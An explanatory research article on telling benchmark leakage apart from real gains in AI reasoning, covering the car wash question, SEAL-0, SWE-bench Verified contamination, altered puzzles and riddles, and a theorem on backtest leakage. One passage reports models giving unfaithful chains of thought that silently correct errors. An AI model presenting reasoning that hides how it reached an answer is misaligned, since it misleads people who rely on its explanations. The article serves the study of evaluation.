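When a problem suddenly becomes famous, testers can give models the same question as the answer spreads, rather than compare older problems with newer ones. The best-documented case is the car wash question. On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to get his car washed. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, so an explanation of the mistake was soon public.

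### The first scores

Four days after the post, Wunderlich reported the first large test in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. He works for Opper, a company that gives programmers access to many developers' models. He asked about a distance of 50 meters, used no system prompt, and made each model choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. When he asked each model once, 11 of the 53 chose "drive".

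He then asked every model ten more times. Five models were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Some of the first results had been luck. Perplexity's Sonar had been right the first time but was wrong in all ten repeats, and GLM-4.7 had been wrong the first time but was right in six of the ten. Of 10,000 people given the same question and the same two choices, 71.5% chose "drive".

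Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the car wash problem with the car wash 100 meters away. Given only the question, the model was right in 0 of 20 tries. It was right in 17 of 20 when the system prompt also told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, and in 6 of 20 when the system prompt gave the car's location but no such steps. The model could evidently solve the problem but usually didn't without those steps, so its score could change a lot without any leaked answer.

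### Retests from March to July

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes a partial repeat of the experiment that Jo ran on a newer model in March. Given the same question and step-by-step system prompt, with extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two models only about 0.4% of the time. Jo didn't test the bare question on Sonnet 4.6, so there is no newer score to compare with the earlier 0 out of 20.

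Christopher Horrocks ran a longer series of tests on the chatbots that ordinary users see. For *The Carwash Test* (2026), he told 20 combinations of system and setting on March 22 that his car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet (30 meters) away. He asked each one once, and 12 (60%) gave the right answer. *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports another 51 runs from May 3, of which 30 (59%) were right. The May runs included several new systems, among them Chinese models that did badly, so the similar percentages don't rule out improvement. But chatbots in general still often got the question wrong 11 weeks after it became widely known.

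The table gives the results that are easiest to compare. "Reasoning" means the setting that lets a model work through a problem before answering.

| Date in 2026 | Tester | Model and setting | Distance | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 19 | Wunderlich | GPT-5, default settings | 50 m | 7 of 10 |
| February 19 | Wunderlich | GPT-5.2, default settings | 50 m | 0 of 10 |
| February 19 | Wunderlich | Claude Opus 4.6, default settings | 50 m | 10 of 10 |
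| February 25 | Jo | Claude Sonnet 4.5, bare question | 100 m | 0 of 20 |
| March 7 | Jo | Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off, step-by-step prompt | 100 m | 100 of 100 |
| March 22 | Horrocks | Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on and off | 30 m | 2 of 2 |
| March 22 | Horrocks | GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 30 m | 0 of 1 |
| April 27 | Horrocks | DeepSeek R1, reasoning on | 30 m | 0 of 1 |
| May 3 | Horrocks | DeepSeek R1, reasoning on | 30 m | 1 of 1 |
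| May 3 | Horrocks | GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5, reasoning off | 30 m | 0 of 3 |
| May 3 | Horrocks | GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5, reasoning on | 30 m | 3 of 3 |
| May 3 | Horrocks | GPT-5.4, reasoning off and on | 30 m | 0 of 2 |

(The February dates are those of publication.)

DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, a change that published solutions might explain. Horrocks says that DeepSeek updated the model in between, but he doesn't say what the update contained or claim to know why the answer changed. The model had only one try on each date, so the difference could also be chance.

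The GPT failures with reasoning off are also not fully independent. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Four separate models are unlikely to do that by chance, so ChatGPT may have sent all four requests to one model or returned a stored reply.

Some newer models did worse than older ones, though the samples are small and the prompts differ. Mistral 3 was right in two of its three modes in March, while its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, was right in none of three in May. Kimi K2.5 was right in five of Wunderlich's ten runs, and Kimi K2.6 was wrong in both of Horrocks's.

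The July evidence comes from related questions. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated requirement, asking about each scenario seven times. When the requirement was that an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash problem, the models chose correctly in 73% of tries, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of tries on these scenarios. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models answered "drive" in 46% of tries on average.

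Li and colleagues conclude that leading models haven't solved the car wash problem. That conclusion is fair for this type of problem, but they dropped their own car wash scenario, among others, because human raters didn't agree on it clearly enough. A model could fail the tire question in July and still answer the famous car wash question correctly.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) give an example of Gemini and DeepSeek recommending a walk to a car wash 50 meters away. Their main test has 1,145 other questions with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. But they built the set from questions that a strong model had failed, so this score doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions, whether or not those questions are widely known.

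### "It's been learned"

In an IBM article that was online by March 6, 19 days after Kévin's post, Marina Danilevsky said the puzzle had "been learned" and would no longer work because it was on Reddit. But hardly any public model could have learned the answer in training by then. Among general models whose dates are known, the shortest gap between the newest training data and release is about three weeks, and most gaps are much longer. The failures Horrocks recorded on March 22 and May 3 also show that many chatbots still got it wrong.

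She could still have been right about later models and some services. A chatbot that searches the web didn't need new training, and a company could have changed its chatbot's system prompt.

Her colleague Chris Hay gave a different explanation in the same article, saying that the models that failed were usually small or had "thinking" switched off. The results for GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 fit this well. Reasoning helps but doesn't guarantee the right answer, since GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6 failed in May with reasoning on, and Mistral 3 had failed in March in its "Think" mode after reasoning for a second.

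If reasoning matters this much, getting a wrong answer on ChatGPT's fast setting in March and a right one on a slower setting in May doesn't show whether the solution leaked. Changing the instructions around the question can also change the result. When Jo put the step-by-step prompt inside the much longer system prompt of an interview-coaching product, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 0 of 20 with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt pushed the model to give its conclusion before reasoning. In one trial, it recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to come too.

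### Why a pass or a fail doesn't settle it

A model can fail a problem even if the answer was available to it. Its training data may have contained too few copies of the answer for the model to memorize it, or the test's wording may not have triggered recall. A model with access to search may not have used it. In April, DeepSeek R1's reasoning reached the right answer but then abandoned it because the model treated the question as a riddle.

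A pass is also ambiguous, because it can have explanations other than leakage or good reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose "drive" in Wunderlich's test because it had calculated that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. A model may also simply tend to recommend driving.

Li and colleagues measured that kind of habit by writing each scenario twice, with and without the requirement. If someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for example, walking is fine. They define a model's selectivity as

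S = p(A) − p(R)

Here p(A) is how often the model picks the more demanding option, such as driving, when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it picks that option when the requirement is removed. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always picks driving scores 0.

In July, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in nearly every scenario with the requirement, but it also picked the demanding option in 18% of tries without it. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%. For the human raters, they were 96% and 10%, but these overstate the raters' accuracy because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters agreed.

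Selectivity partly corrects for leakage. If a model gives the answer "drive" too often because it saw that answer in thousands of posts, p(A) and p(R) both rise and the increases cancel out. But if it has memorized the answer to one particular wording, only p(A) rises, and selectivity increases just as it would if the model had reasoned its way to the answer.

A change in how a model is tested can also look like learning. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights, which don't change. In Wunderlich's test, it was right once in ten tries. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities it gave to "walk" and "drive" straight after the question, without letting it write an answer. It gave "drive" the higher probability in all six wordings of the car wash question at 100 meters, typically by odds of about 11 to 1. Someone who ran the first test in February and the second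 in June might have concluded that the model had learned the answer in between.

The same researchers varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. If a model had accounted for the need to bring the car, distance wouldn't have affected its answer about the car wash. In all seven models they tested, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car only shifted that preference toward driving. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking, even to get coffee 10 meters away.

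The other six models switched to "drive" for the car wash only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Tests that use 30, 50 and 100 meters are therefore not quite the same problem. The difference is probably small for most models, but it could change the result for a model that gives each answer about half the time.

### What the dates can rule out

For some models, dates alone rule out training-time leakage. If the model is a known snapshot whose training data all predates the public solution, and search and memory are off, the solution cannot have affected the answer. The leakage effect L is then zero, and the observed success rate estimates p₀.

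GPT-5 meets the condition on training data because its stated cutoff is September 30, 2024, and it was released in August 2025, six months before Kévin's post. Wunderlich used it through an API without memory, and models accessed that way normally search only if the programmer gives them a search tool. Its seven correct answers out of ten therefore can't come from the February explanations. An older riddle of the same kind could have helped, but that would not be leakage of this solution.

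The evidence from the five models with perfect scores is nearly as clear, because they were all available within four days of the post, much too soon for a general model to have trained on it. They could therefore solve the question reliably before training-time leakage was possible. If their successors also solve it, leakage isn't needed to explain their success.

OpenAI's web data for GPT-5.5 ends in December 2025, but the model's latest training data of any kind is from February 2026, so it could in principle include material from the two weeks after the post. Leakage through training is still unlikely to explain why GPT-5.5 passed in May with reasoning on. However, the training dates can't rule out that the model found the solution through web search, because the methodology page for *The Carwash Test* doesn't mention turning search off.

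The solution appears to have been reachable by search. In February, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* quoted Google's search AI explaining the trap, after a user asked about a car wash question that most AI gets wrong. Perplexity, one of the four chatbots that failed on February 15, answered correctly on March 28 and cited Reddit. This is the most plausible case of leakage in the series, but there was only one run on each date, the wording differed, and Horrocks doesn't report what the Reddit page said.

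Training data dates can rule out leakage, but they can't show that it happened. A model with newer data may have seen the solution, but it probably also reasons better. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, whose data runs well past February and could easily include the car wash answer.

### SEAL-0 before and after its release

A public test set called SEAL-0 has scores from before and after its release. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, wrote its 111 factual questions so that a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They kept only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both and Llama 4 Scout failed on all of 10 to 15 attempts. The set went onto Hugging Face in June 2025. The researchers plot scores from before and after the release side by side, and their results include these:

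| Model | Tested | Training cutoff | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | before release | May 2024 | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | before release | May 2024 | not tested | 14.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | after release | May 2024 | 6.3% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | after release | September 2024 | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | after release | June 2024 | 0.9% | 7.2% |

The best score with search roughly tripled after the dataset's release, but the earlier score was from o3 and the later one from GPT-5. Pham and colleagues don't report a score for o3 after the release, which would have shown whether the same model did better once the answers were public. GPT-5 may be better at weighing conflicting pages, or it may have found the answers on Hugging Face. The researchers say they can't prevent models from opening links to the dataset.

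If GPT-5's cutoff covers all its training data, its score of 15.3% (17 questions) without search can't come from training on SEAL-0, because the set didn't exist yet. GPT-5 mini is even more useful for comparison with o3 because the two have the same cutoff. It answered 7 questions without search and 46 with it, so nearly all of its lead over o3 depends on what it found by searching or how well it used those results. The scores don't show how much of that lead came from leakage.

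GPT-OSS-120B's low score with search is only weak evidence that the answers weren't easy to find online. The researchers pasted Google results into its prompt, whereas GPT-5 could use ChatGPT's own search, which may find pages that aren't among the first Google results.

How the researchers chose the questions exaggerates the contrast with the oldest models. GPT-4.1 scores zero because they removed every question it had answered correctly. The comparison between GPT-5 and o3 is fairer, since the researchers used neither model to choose the questions. Some of the correct answers also change over time, and Pham and colleagues update them, so parts of the test aren't fixed problems.

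Later models' scores are even harder to interpret. In a conference poster, Pham and colleagues say that Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have used the dataset. They probably mean that the developers tested their models on it, but a developer that does this has the answers and a reason to improve its models' scores.

The same problem affects larger tests. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, in August 2024, and developers widely used it to report progress. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a different test. In OpenAI's view, then, 18 months of rising scores on those tasks reflect a mix of better programming and leakage.

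### Publishing a solution on purpose

In all these cases, the solution became public without anyone planning an experiment around it. A tester could instead measure how often a model solves an unpublished problem, post the solution, and keep testing the same model on the problem.

Some experiments on leakage come close to this. Guerra and colleagues planted invented claims on the web, as did Liu and colleagues. For these claims, p₀ was about zero, so when a chatbot repeated one, it was almost always because the claim had been published. Schaeffer and colleagues controlled the number of leaked copies, but only in small models they trained themselves.

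None of these three experiments tested a released model on a reasoning problem before and after publishing the solution. The effect of publication is harder to measure for a reasoning problem than for a planted false claim, because a model may solve the problem unaided. If a model already succeeds 70% of the time, as GPT-5 did on the car wash question, publication can add at most 30 percentage points, and ten tries on each date would usually be too few to detect even a gain that large.

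## Can the answer itself show that it was recalled?

A tester often doesn't know what a model's training data contained, but can examine the model's answers. If the model memorized a public solution, its answers may go wrong when the problem changes, or they may contain traces of the solution's text. Several tests can detect these signs. They are most useful for training-time leakage, since a search log is better evidence of what a model found on the web.

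### One puzzle, five tests

All of the tests can be applied to a well-known puzzle that Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) use as an example in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color?

The chameleons can't all become the same color. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one color, the other two counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and repeatedly adding or subtracting 3 can't bring any of these to zero.

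Suppose that somebody posted this solution with a slip in it, giving the total as 44 chameleons instead of 45.

| Test | What the model gets | What recall predicts | What reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the problem | Fans of three soccer clubs instead of chameleons | Fewer right answers, if the memory depends on the wording | As many right answers as before |
| Change the numbers | 14, 16 and 18 chameleons | "No", perhaps with the old numbers in the working | "No", with the new numbers |
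| Reverse the answer | 13, 16 and 17 chameleons | "No" | "Yes" |
| Look for copied details | The original puzzle | A total of 44 | A total of 45 |
| Allow no working | The original puzzle, with only "yes" or "no" allowed | About as many right answers as with working | Fewer right answers |

With 13 purple, 16 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, the answer is "yes". One yellow chameleon can meet one maroon, and both turn purple. That leaves 15 purple and 15 yellow, which can meet in pairs until every chameleon is maroon. The version with 14, 16 and 18 is a weaker test, because repeating a memorized "no" still gives the right answer.

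Picking the numbers at random would also be a mistake, because a model that always said "yes" would score about 78%. The answer is "no" only when the three counts leave three different remainders after division by 3, which happens for about two in nine random sets.

### When rewording lowers the score

A variant is a reworded or renumbered version of a problem that needs the same reasoning. Testers often treat a lower score on variants as a sign of recall, but rewording can also lower scores for other reasons.

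*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to reword questions from tests in which a model answers questions about long documents. On one of these tests, 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50%, and the researchers see such drops as evidence of memorization. But four of the nine models did better on the reworded questions, and Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. Losing the benefit of a memorized answer can't raise a score, so either the rewording changed how hard some questions were or the scores were very noisy. Either could also explain part of Qwen's drop.

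*Humanity's First Exam* shows that models can fail on variants even with no public solution to recall. Kelly and colleagues wrote new prompts for it, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each prompt belongs to a family of four. The other three change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Google keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

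The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right on every try. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each question right gets four in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Occasional errors alone can produce a drop this large.

The exam doesn't show how much harder variants are than originals, because its strict score combines variants with repeated tries. Its prompts are also unusual, since Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. But tests of logic puzzles can have the same scoring problem. A tester who compares one success on the original with success on every variant will see a drop even if the variants are no harder. A fair test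 would compare average success rates over many tries at each version.

### LiveCodeBench before and after rewriting

Rewording can also change how scores depend on a problem's date. LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated programming problems, and several models did worse on those from after their training cutoffs. In *Test of Time* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini rewrite 400 of these problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. An array might become a list of weights, or parentheses might become brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs, but this drop disappeared on the rewritten problems.

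Zhang and colleagues think the models could no longer recognize the older problems, and so lost the advantage of having seen them. Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, because memorizing the original problems did not help their small models on variants.

But the rewriting may have made the newer problems easier instead. The 400 problems date from May 2023 to March 2024, and o4-mini's training cutoff is June 2024. Its training data could have included solutions to all of them, and its rewritten versions could have hinted at the method. Such hints would help GPT-4o most on the problems that were not in its own training data.

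Mistakes in the rewritten problems, or chance, may also have hidden a fall that was still there. The experiment covered only two models, and the paper reports no statistical test for it.

These explanations predict different changes in the scores. If the models lost the benefit of recall, scores on the older problems should have gone down. Hints would have raised scores on the newer problems, and faulty rewriting would have lowered scores on both. Zhang and colleagues discuss only whether the fall after the cutoff disappeared, so the result supports their explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

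The same rewriting had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about news events. GPT-4o mini still did worse on events from after its cutoff, though the gap shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 percentage points. GPT-4 had done 1.0 point worse on the newer events, but after the rewriting it did 2.8 points better on them. Losing the benefit of recall might remove a gap, but it wouldn't make a model do better on events it had never read about than on older ones.

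Zhang and colleagues also tried to trace answers to their sources in OLMo 2, a model with public training data. They picked 40 scientific papers from that data and prepared two questions on each, a fill-in-the-blank question made from the paper's own summary and a question that o4-mini wrote. They then estimated how strongly each of 10,000 training documents had influenced the model on each question. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 31 of the 40 fill-in questions, but for only 7 of the 40 that o4-mini wrote.

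This supports the idea that new wording makes recall less likely, although the two kinds of question also ask for different things. Seven out of 40 is still far more than chance would produce among 10,000 documents. Zhang and colleagues warn that the lack of a fall after the cutoff doesn't rule out leaks.

### Making the published answer wrong

Changing a problem so that its answer is reversed is a better test than rewording it, because recall and reasoning then lead to different answers. Malek and colleagues did this by making 97 well-known puzzles trivial. Their version of the chameleon puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off. Models that did well on the original puzzles often failed the trivial versions and reused steps from the original solutions.

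A model could also fail a trivial puzzle because it can't solve that kind of problem at all. To check this, the researchers gave 64 of the trivial puzzles a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third club when they meet. Every model did better with the new setting, so at least some of the failures came from the resemblance to famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles and found that they, too, often drew memorized solutions that no longer fit.

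Riddles provide the most direct evidence that memory causes such mistakes. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles, for example by having the cowboy leave on Monday. Nine models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the real ones.

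The researchers also gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The more closely a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is hard to explain without recall, because if the well-remembered riddles were just easier, their altered versions should have been easier too.

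Some of the mistakes may be reasonable, though. A model might assume that the user misquoted a famous riddle and answer the one the user probably meant. Some of the altered riddles are also odd, such as "What do you call a fly with wings?" The models also had to answer with reasoning off and a one-sentence explanation, so the scores don't measure what the models could do with more time.

### Rewriting a leaked test

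*LastingBench* uses the same idea to repair tests that may have leaked. Its program flags a question if a model can answer it without the documents, fails a reworded version, or still gives the original answer after the question is changed to contradict that answer. Using DeepSeek-R1, Fang and colleagues flagged between 61% and 81% of the questions in four test sets. The program then finds the passages that support each answer and rewrites them to support a different one, for example by replacing Dubai with Mars.

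Most models scored lower on the rewritten tests. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 30% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents.

The share of flagged questions probably overstates leakage. The published algorithm flags a question whenever the model fails the reworded version, even if it also failed the original, so it counts hard questions as leaked. GPT-4o answered 41% of HotpotQA's questions without the documents, but those questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which a model can learn without training on the test.

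Part of the drop may also come from how strange the new documents are. Scores on HotpotQA fell less when the researchers substituted a random answer than when they chose the rewrite that most contradicted what the model knew. A memorized answer is wrong in both cases, so something else must explain the difference. Models may be less likely to use a document that moves something from Dubai to Mars. The rewritten documents can still be useful for testing reading, because a model can no longer score by recalling the old answer.

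### Copied details and errors

A public solution contains arbitrary choices that somebody who hadn't seen it would be unlikely to repeat. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI describes a programming task whose hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The model must have recalled this, but it could have learned it from the software's release notes without having seen the solution to the task.

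Other examples are harder to explain that way. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, along with the exact lines that the published fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of another fix when the prompt identified the task only by its ID. GPT-5, which had seen the fixes, wrote the questions and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this. The examples show that the models could recite parts of a solution on request, but not that they relied on this memory when solving the tasks normally.

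Copied errors are better evidence of recall than copied facts, because two people who solve a problem correctly may write the same thing. The mistaken total of 44 chameleons would be a good marker, since few models would make that error by themselves, but a common mistake would be a poor marker. A model that gives the right total may still have recalled the solution and corrected the error.

Wrong answers in a published test can serve as markers too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) applies this idea to tests in which a model chooses the meaning of a word in a sentence. If a model memorized the published answers, its score should fall on the items that experts later corrected, because it would keep giving the old answers. The paper calls this "evidence, not proof" and says the check can't detect a model that memorized the correct usage from somewhere else.

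*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reports a test for recall that doesn't depend on finding an error. The researchers removed clues from public logic puzzles so that the original solution became one of several valid ones. A model that had memorized the original solution should choose it unusually often. Three fairly small models didn't. Their preference for the original solution was within 0.6 percentage points of the forecast, with a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. Nobody knows whether the models had seen these puzzles, so the result doesn't show that the models had forgotten them.

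The same experiment shows why matching answers can mislead. In 119 of 144 comparisons, two models favored the same solution to a puzzle, but that solution was the published one in only about a third of those cases. Models can agree on an arbitrary answer because they work through the possibilities in a similar order.

A right answer that follows bad reasoning can also look like recall, as if the model knew the answer and made up an argument for it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for "restoration errors", where a model makes a mistake in its working and later corrects it without saying so. These errors appeared only on problems that had probably leaked, but all the test sets contained problems from before the models' cutoffs, so this doesn't establish a link between the errors and leakage. Models also used illogical shortcuts on problems too new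 for them to have memorized.

### Answers with no room for working

A model that needs to work through the chameleon puzzle should do worse when it can say only "yes" or "no", but the restriction should matter much less for a model that remembers the answer. The tester has to turn reasoning off, because otherwise a reasoning model could work out the answer before writing that one word.

A right answer without working can have causes other than recall. An easy problem may need no written steps, and some models tend to give the same answer whatever the question. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered "No" to almost every question about prime numbers, and a model with that tendency on the original chameleon puzzle would get it right every time. Asking about 13, 16 and 17 chameleons as well, where the correct answer is yes, would help detect this, but a model that answered "no" to both versions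 could be showing the same tendency or recalling the original answer.

Leaving out part of the problem rules out some of these explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test in which a model gets only part of a problem, such as the first 60%, and researchers check whether its continuation contains the right answer. If a model sees only the numbers of chameleons, then supplies the rule about meetings and concludes that they can't all become the same color, it has almost certainly seen the puzzle. But it may have memorized only the question and solved it after filling in the rest. Even a model that can recite the whole solution may be able to solve the puzzle without relying on it.

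### Recalling an answer or learning a method

All of these tests can also miss leakage. Suppose that a model learned from the posted solution that the differences change only in steps of 3. It could then solve the puzzle if the chameleons were replaced by soccer fans, the numbers were changed or the answer was reversed. It would count 45 chameleons and copy no mistakes. Its answers would show real reasoning, but the method would come from the posted solution.

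By the definition in the first section, this is leakage if publishing the solution made the model more likely to solve the puzzle. OpenAI takes a similar view of training on test problems, comparing it to giving students the problems and solutions before a test, which helps them even if they don't memorize the answers. But students also learn methods from worked examples, and nobody calls it cheating when they use those methods on new problems.

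Whether the success should count depends on what the tester wants to know. It counts if the tester needs a model for puzzles like this one, because the method will work on the next puzzle too. But solving variants, however many, doesn't show that the model can come up with such an idea by itself. Nor does it show that the model has become better at reasoning in general, since it may have improved only on this kind of problem.

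Problems less similar to the original can show how much the model learned. For example, a new puzzle about coins might depend on a different quantity that no move can change. If the model solves every version of the chameleon puzzle but fails the coin puzzle, it has probably learned a narrow trick. If it also solves the coin puzzle, it may have learned the general idea from the posted solution or become better at reasoning in some other way, and its answers would look the same in either case.

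## How can leakage be separated from a real gain in ability?

A rise in a model's score after solutions are published combines the effect of leakage with the change in p₀, the success rate without those solutions. If the score rises from 40% to 70%, leakage could account for anywhere from none to all of the 30 points, or for more than 30 if the model would otherwise have got worse.

Comparing problems from before and after a training cutoff has the same difficulty. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) proved that scores alone can't show how much a model gains from leakage, and worked out what else a tester needs to know. They studied forecasts, but most of their results also apply to puzzles.

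### A leakage check that clean models fail

Researchers often test forecasting by "backtesting", which means asking a model for the probability of an event whose outcome they already know. A model whose training data included the outcome can do well without being good at forecasting. The usual check is whether the model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones.

Zhang and Stadie divide a backtest score into skill, recency and leakage. The test is supposed to measure skill. Leakage is knowledge of the outcome, while recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close an event is to the training cutoff. A model with data up to December will tend to make worse forecasts for July than for January, because its data is more out of date by July.

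To find out whether recency could fool the usual check, they tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after a model's documented cutoff, so the model couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. The score for each forecast was

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²

Here Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, P is the model's probability, and c is the probability that a crowd of human forecasters gave beforehand. A positive score means the model beat the crowd.

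The researchers then split each model's questions into an older and a newer half. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Someone running the usual check would have concluded that four of the five models, all except MiniMax-M3, had seen the answers.

When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to the same period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap therefore depended on the length of the period the questions covered. Recency would explain this, but the crowd may also have been easier to beat on the older questions. In both cases, the check wrongly indicates leakage.

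### Why more scores don't help

Let m be a model's average error on questions from before its cutoff, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let m₀ be the error it would have had with legitimate knowledge only, and let L be the amount by which leakage lowers the error:

m = m₀ − L

The backtest measures only m. Zhang and Stadie's theorem assumes that leakage doesn't increase the average error before the cutoff and has no effect after it. The proof shows that many different amounts of leakage would produce exactly the same scores. Pick any number t between 0 and 1, and suppose that

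m₀ = m + t(1 − m) and L = t(1 − m)

Every value of t fits the data perfectly, because m₀ − L equals m whatever t is. As t goes from 0 to 1, L takes every value from 0 to 1 − m, which is its maximum because m₀ can't be more than 1. Adding questions makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't narrow the range for L.

If the average squared error is 0.15, for example, leakage could be anything from 0 to 0.85. The top of this range is far-fetched, since the model would have to be certain and wrong about everything without leakage. Always answering "50%" gives an average squared error of 0.25. If we assume that the model would do at least that well without leakage, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. But that assumption doesn't come from the scores, and by the theorem, some such outside information is necessary.

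The theorem also applies to right-or-wrong scoring, where the error is the share of wrong answers. If a model solves 70% of a set of puzzles, leakage could account for anything from 0 to 70 percentage points. Recency matters much less here, because recent news doesn't help a model solve a puzzle about chameleons. But p₀ also depends on how hard the problems are and how good the model is, and the scores don't separate these from leakage.

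### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how much a model gains if it remembers an outcome only partly. Let H be the forecast it would have made honestly, and suppose that leakage moves this forecast a fraction w of the way toward the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

The remaining distance from the outcome is P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y). If b is the honest squared error, (H − Y)², then the error with leakage is (1 − w)²b. The amount saved is

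b − (1 − w)²b = b · w(2 − w)

With w = ½, the factor w(2 − w) is ½ × 1½, or 75%. If an event happened and the honest forecast was 40%, the squared error is 0.36. Moving halfway to certainty raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the squared error to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is three quarters of the reduction with a perfect memory. Even w = 0.3 gives 51% of the full benefit. The early part of the move reduces the error most because squaring gives large errors extra weight.

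This 75% rule doesn't carry over to problems with right-or-wrong scoring. For those, Zhang and Stadie suppose that the model reproduces the leaked solution with probability w and otherwise tries to solve the problem itself:

p₁ = (1 − w)p₀ + w, so L = w(1 − p₀)

A model that solves 20% of problems by itself and recalls the published solution half the time will get 60% right. That is a gain of 40 points out of a possible 80, so recalling half the solutions gives half the possible benefit. Leakage still helps most where the model would otherwise do badly.

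### Where the missing information can come from

Zhang and Stadie suggest three ways to get information that the scores don't contain. The one that needs the least extra data is regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump in errors at the training cutoff. It assumes that without leakage, a model's performance would change only gradually around that date. If so, the leakage right at the cutoff is

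J = (error just after the cutoff) − (error just before it)

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports large jumps of this kind. Average squared error rose by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 at its September 2024 cutoff and by about 0.17 for DeepSeek V3.2 at its January 2025 cutoff. If newer questions were harder, both models should have got worse at the same date. Human forecasters also found the questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard, with errors of 0.232 and 0.243.

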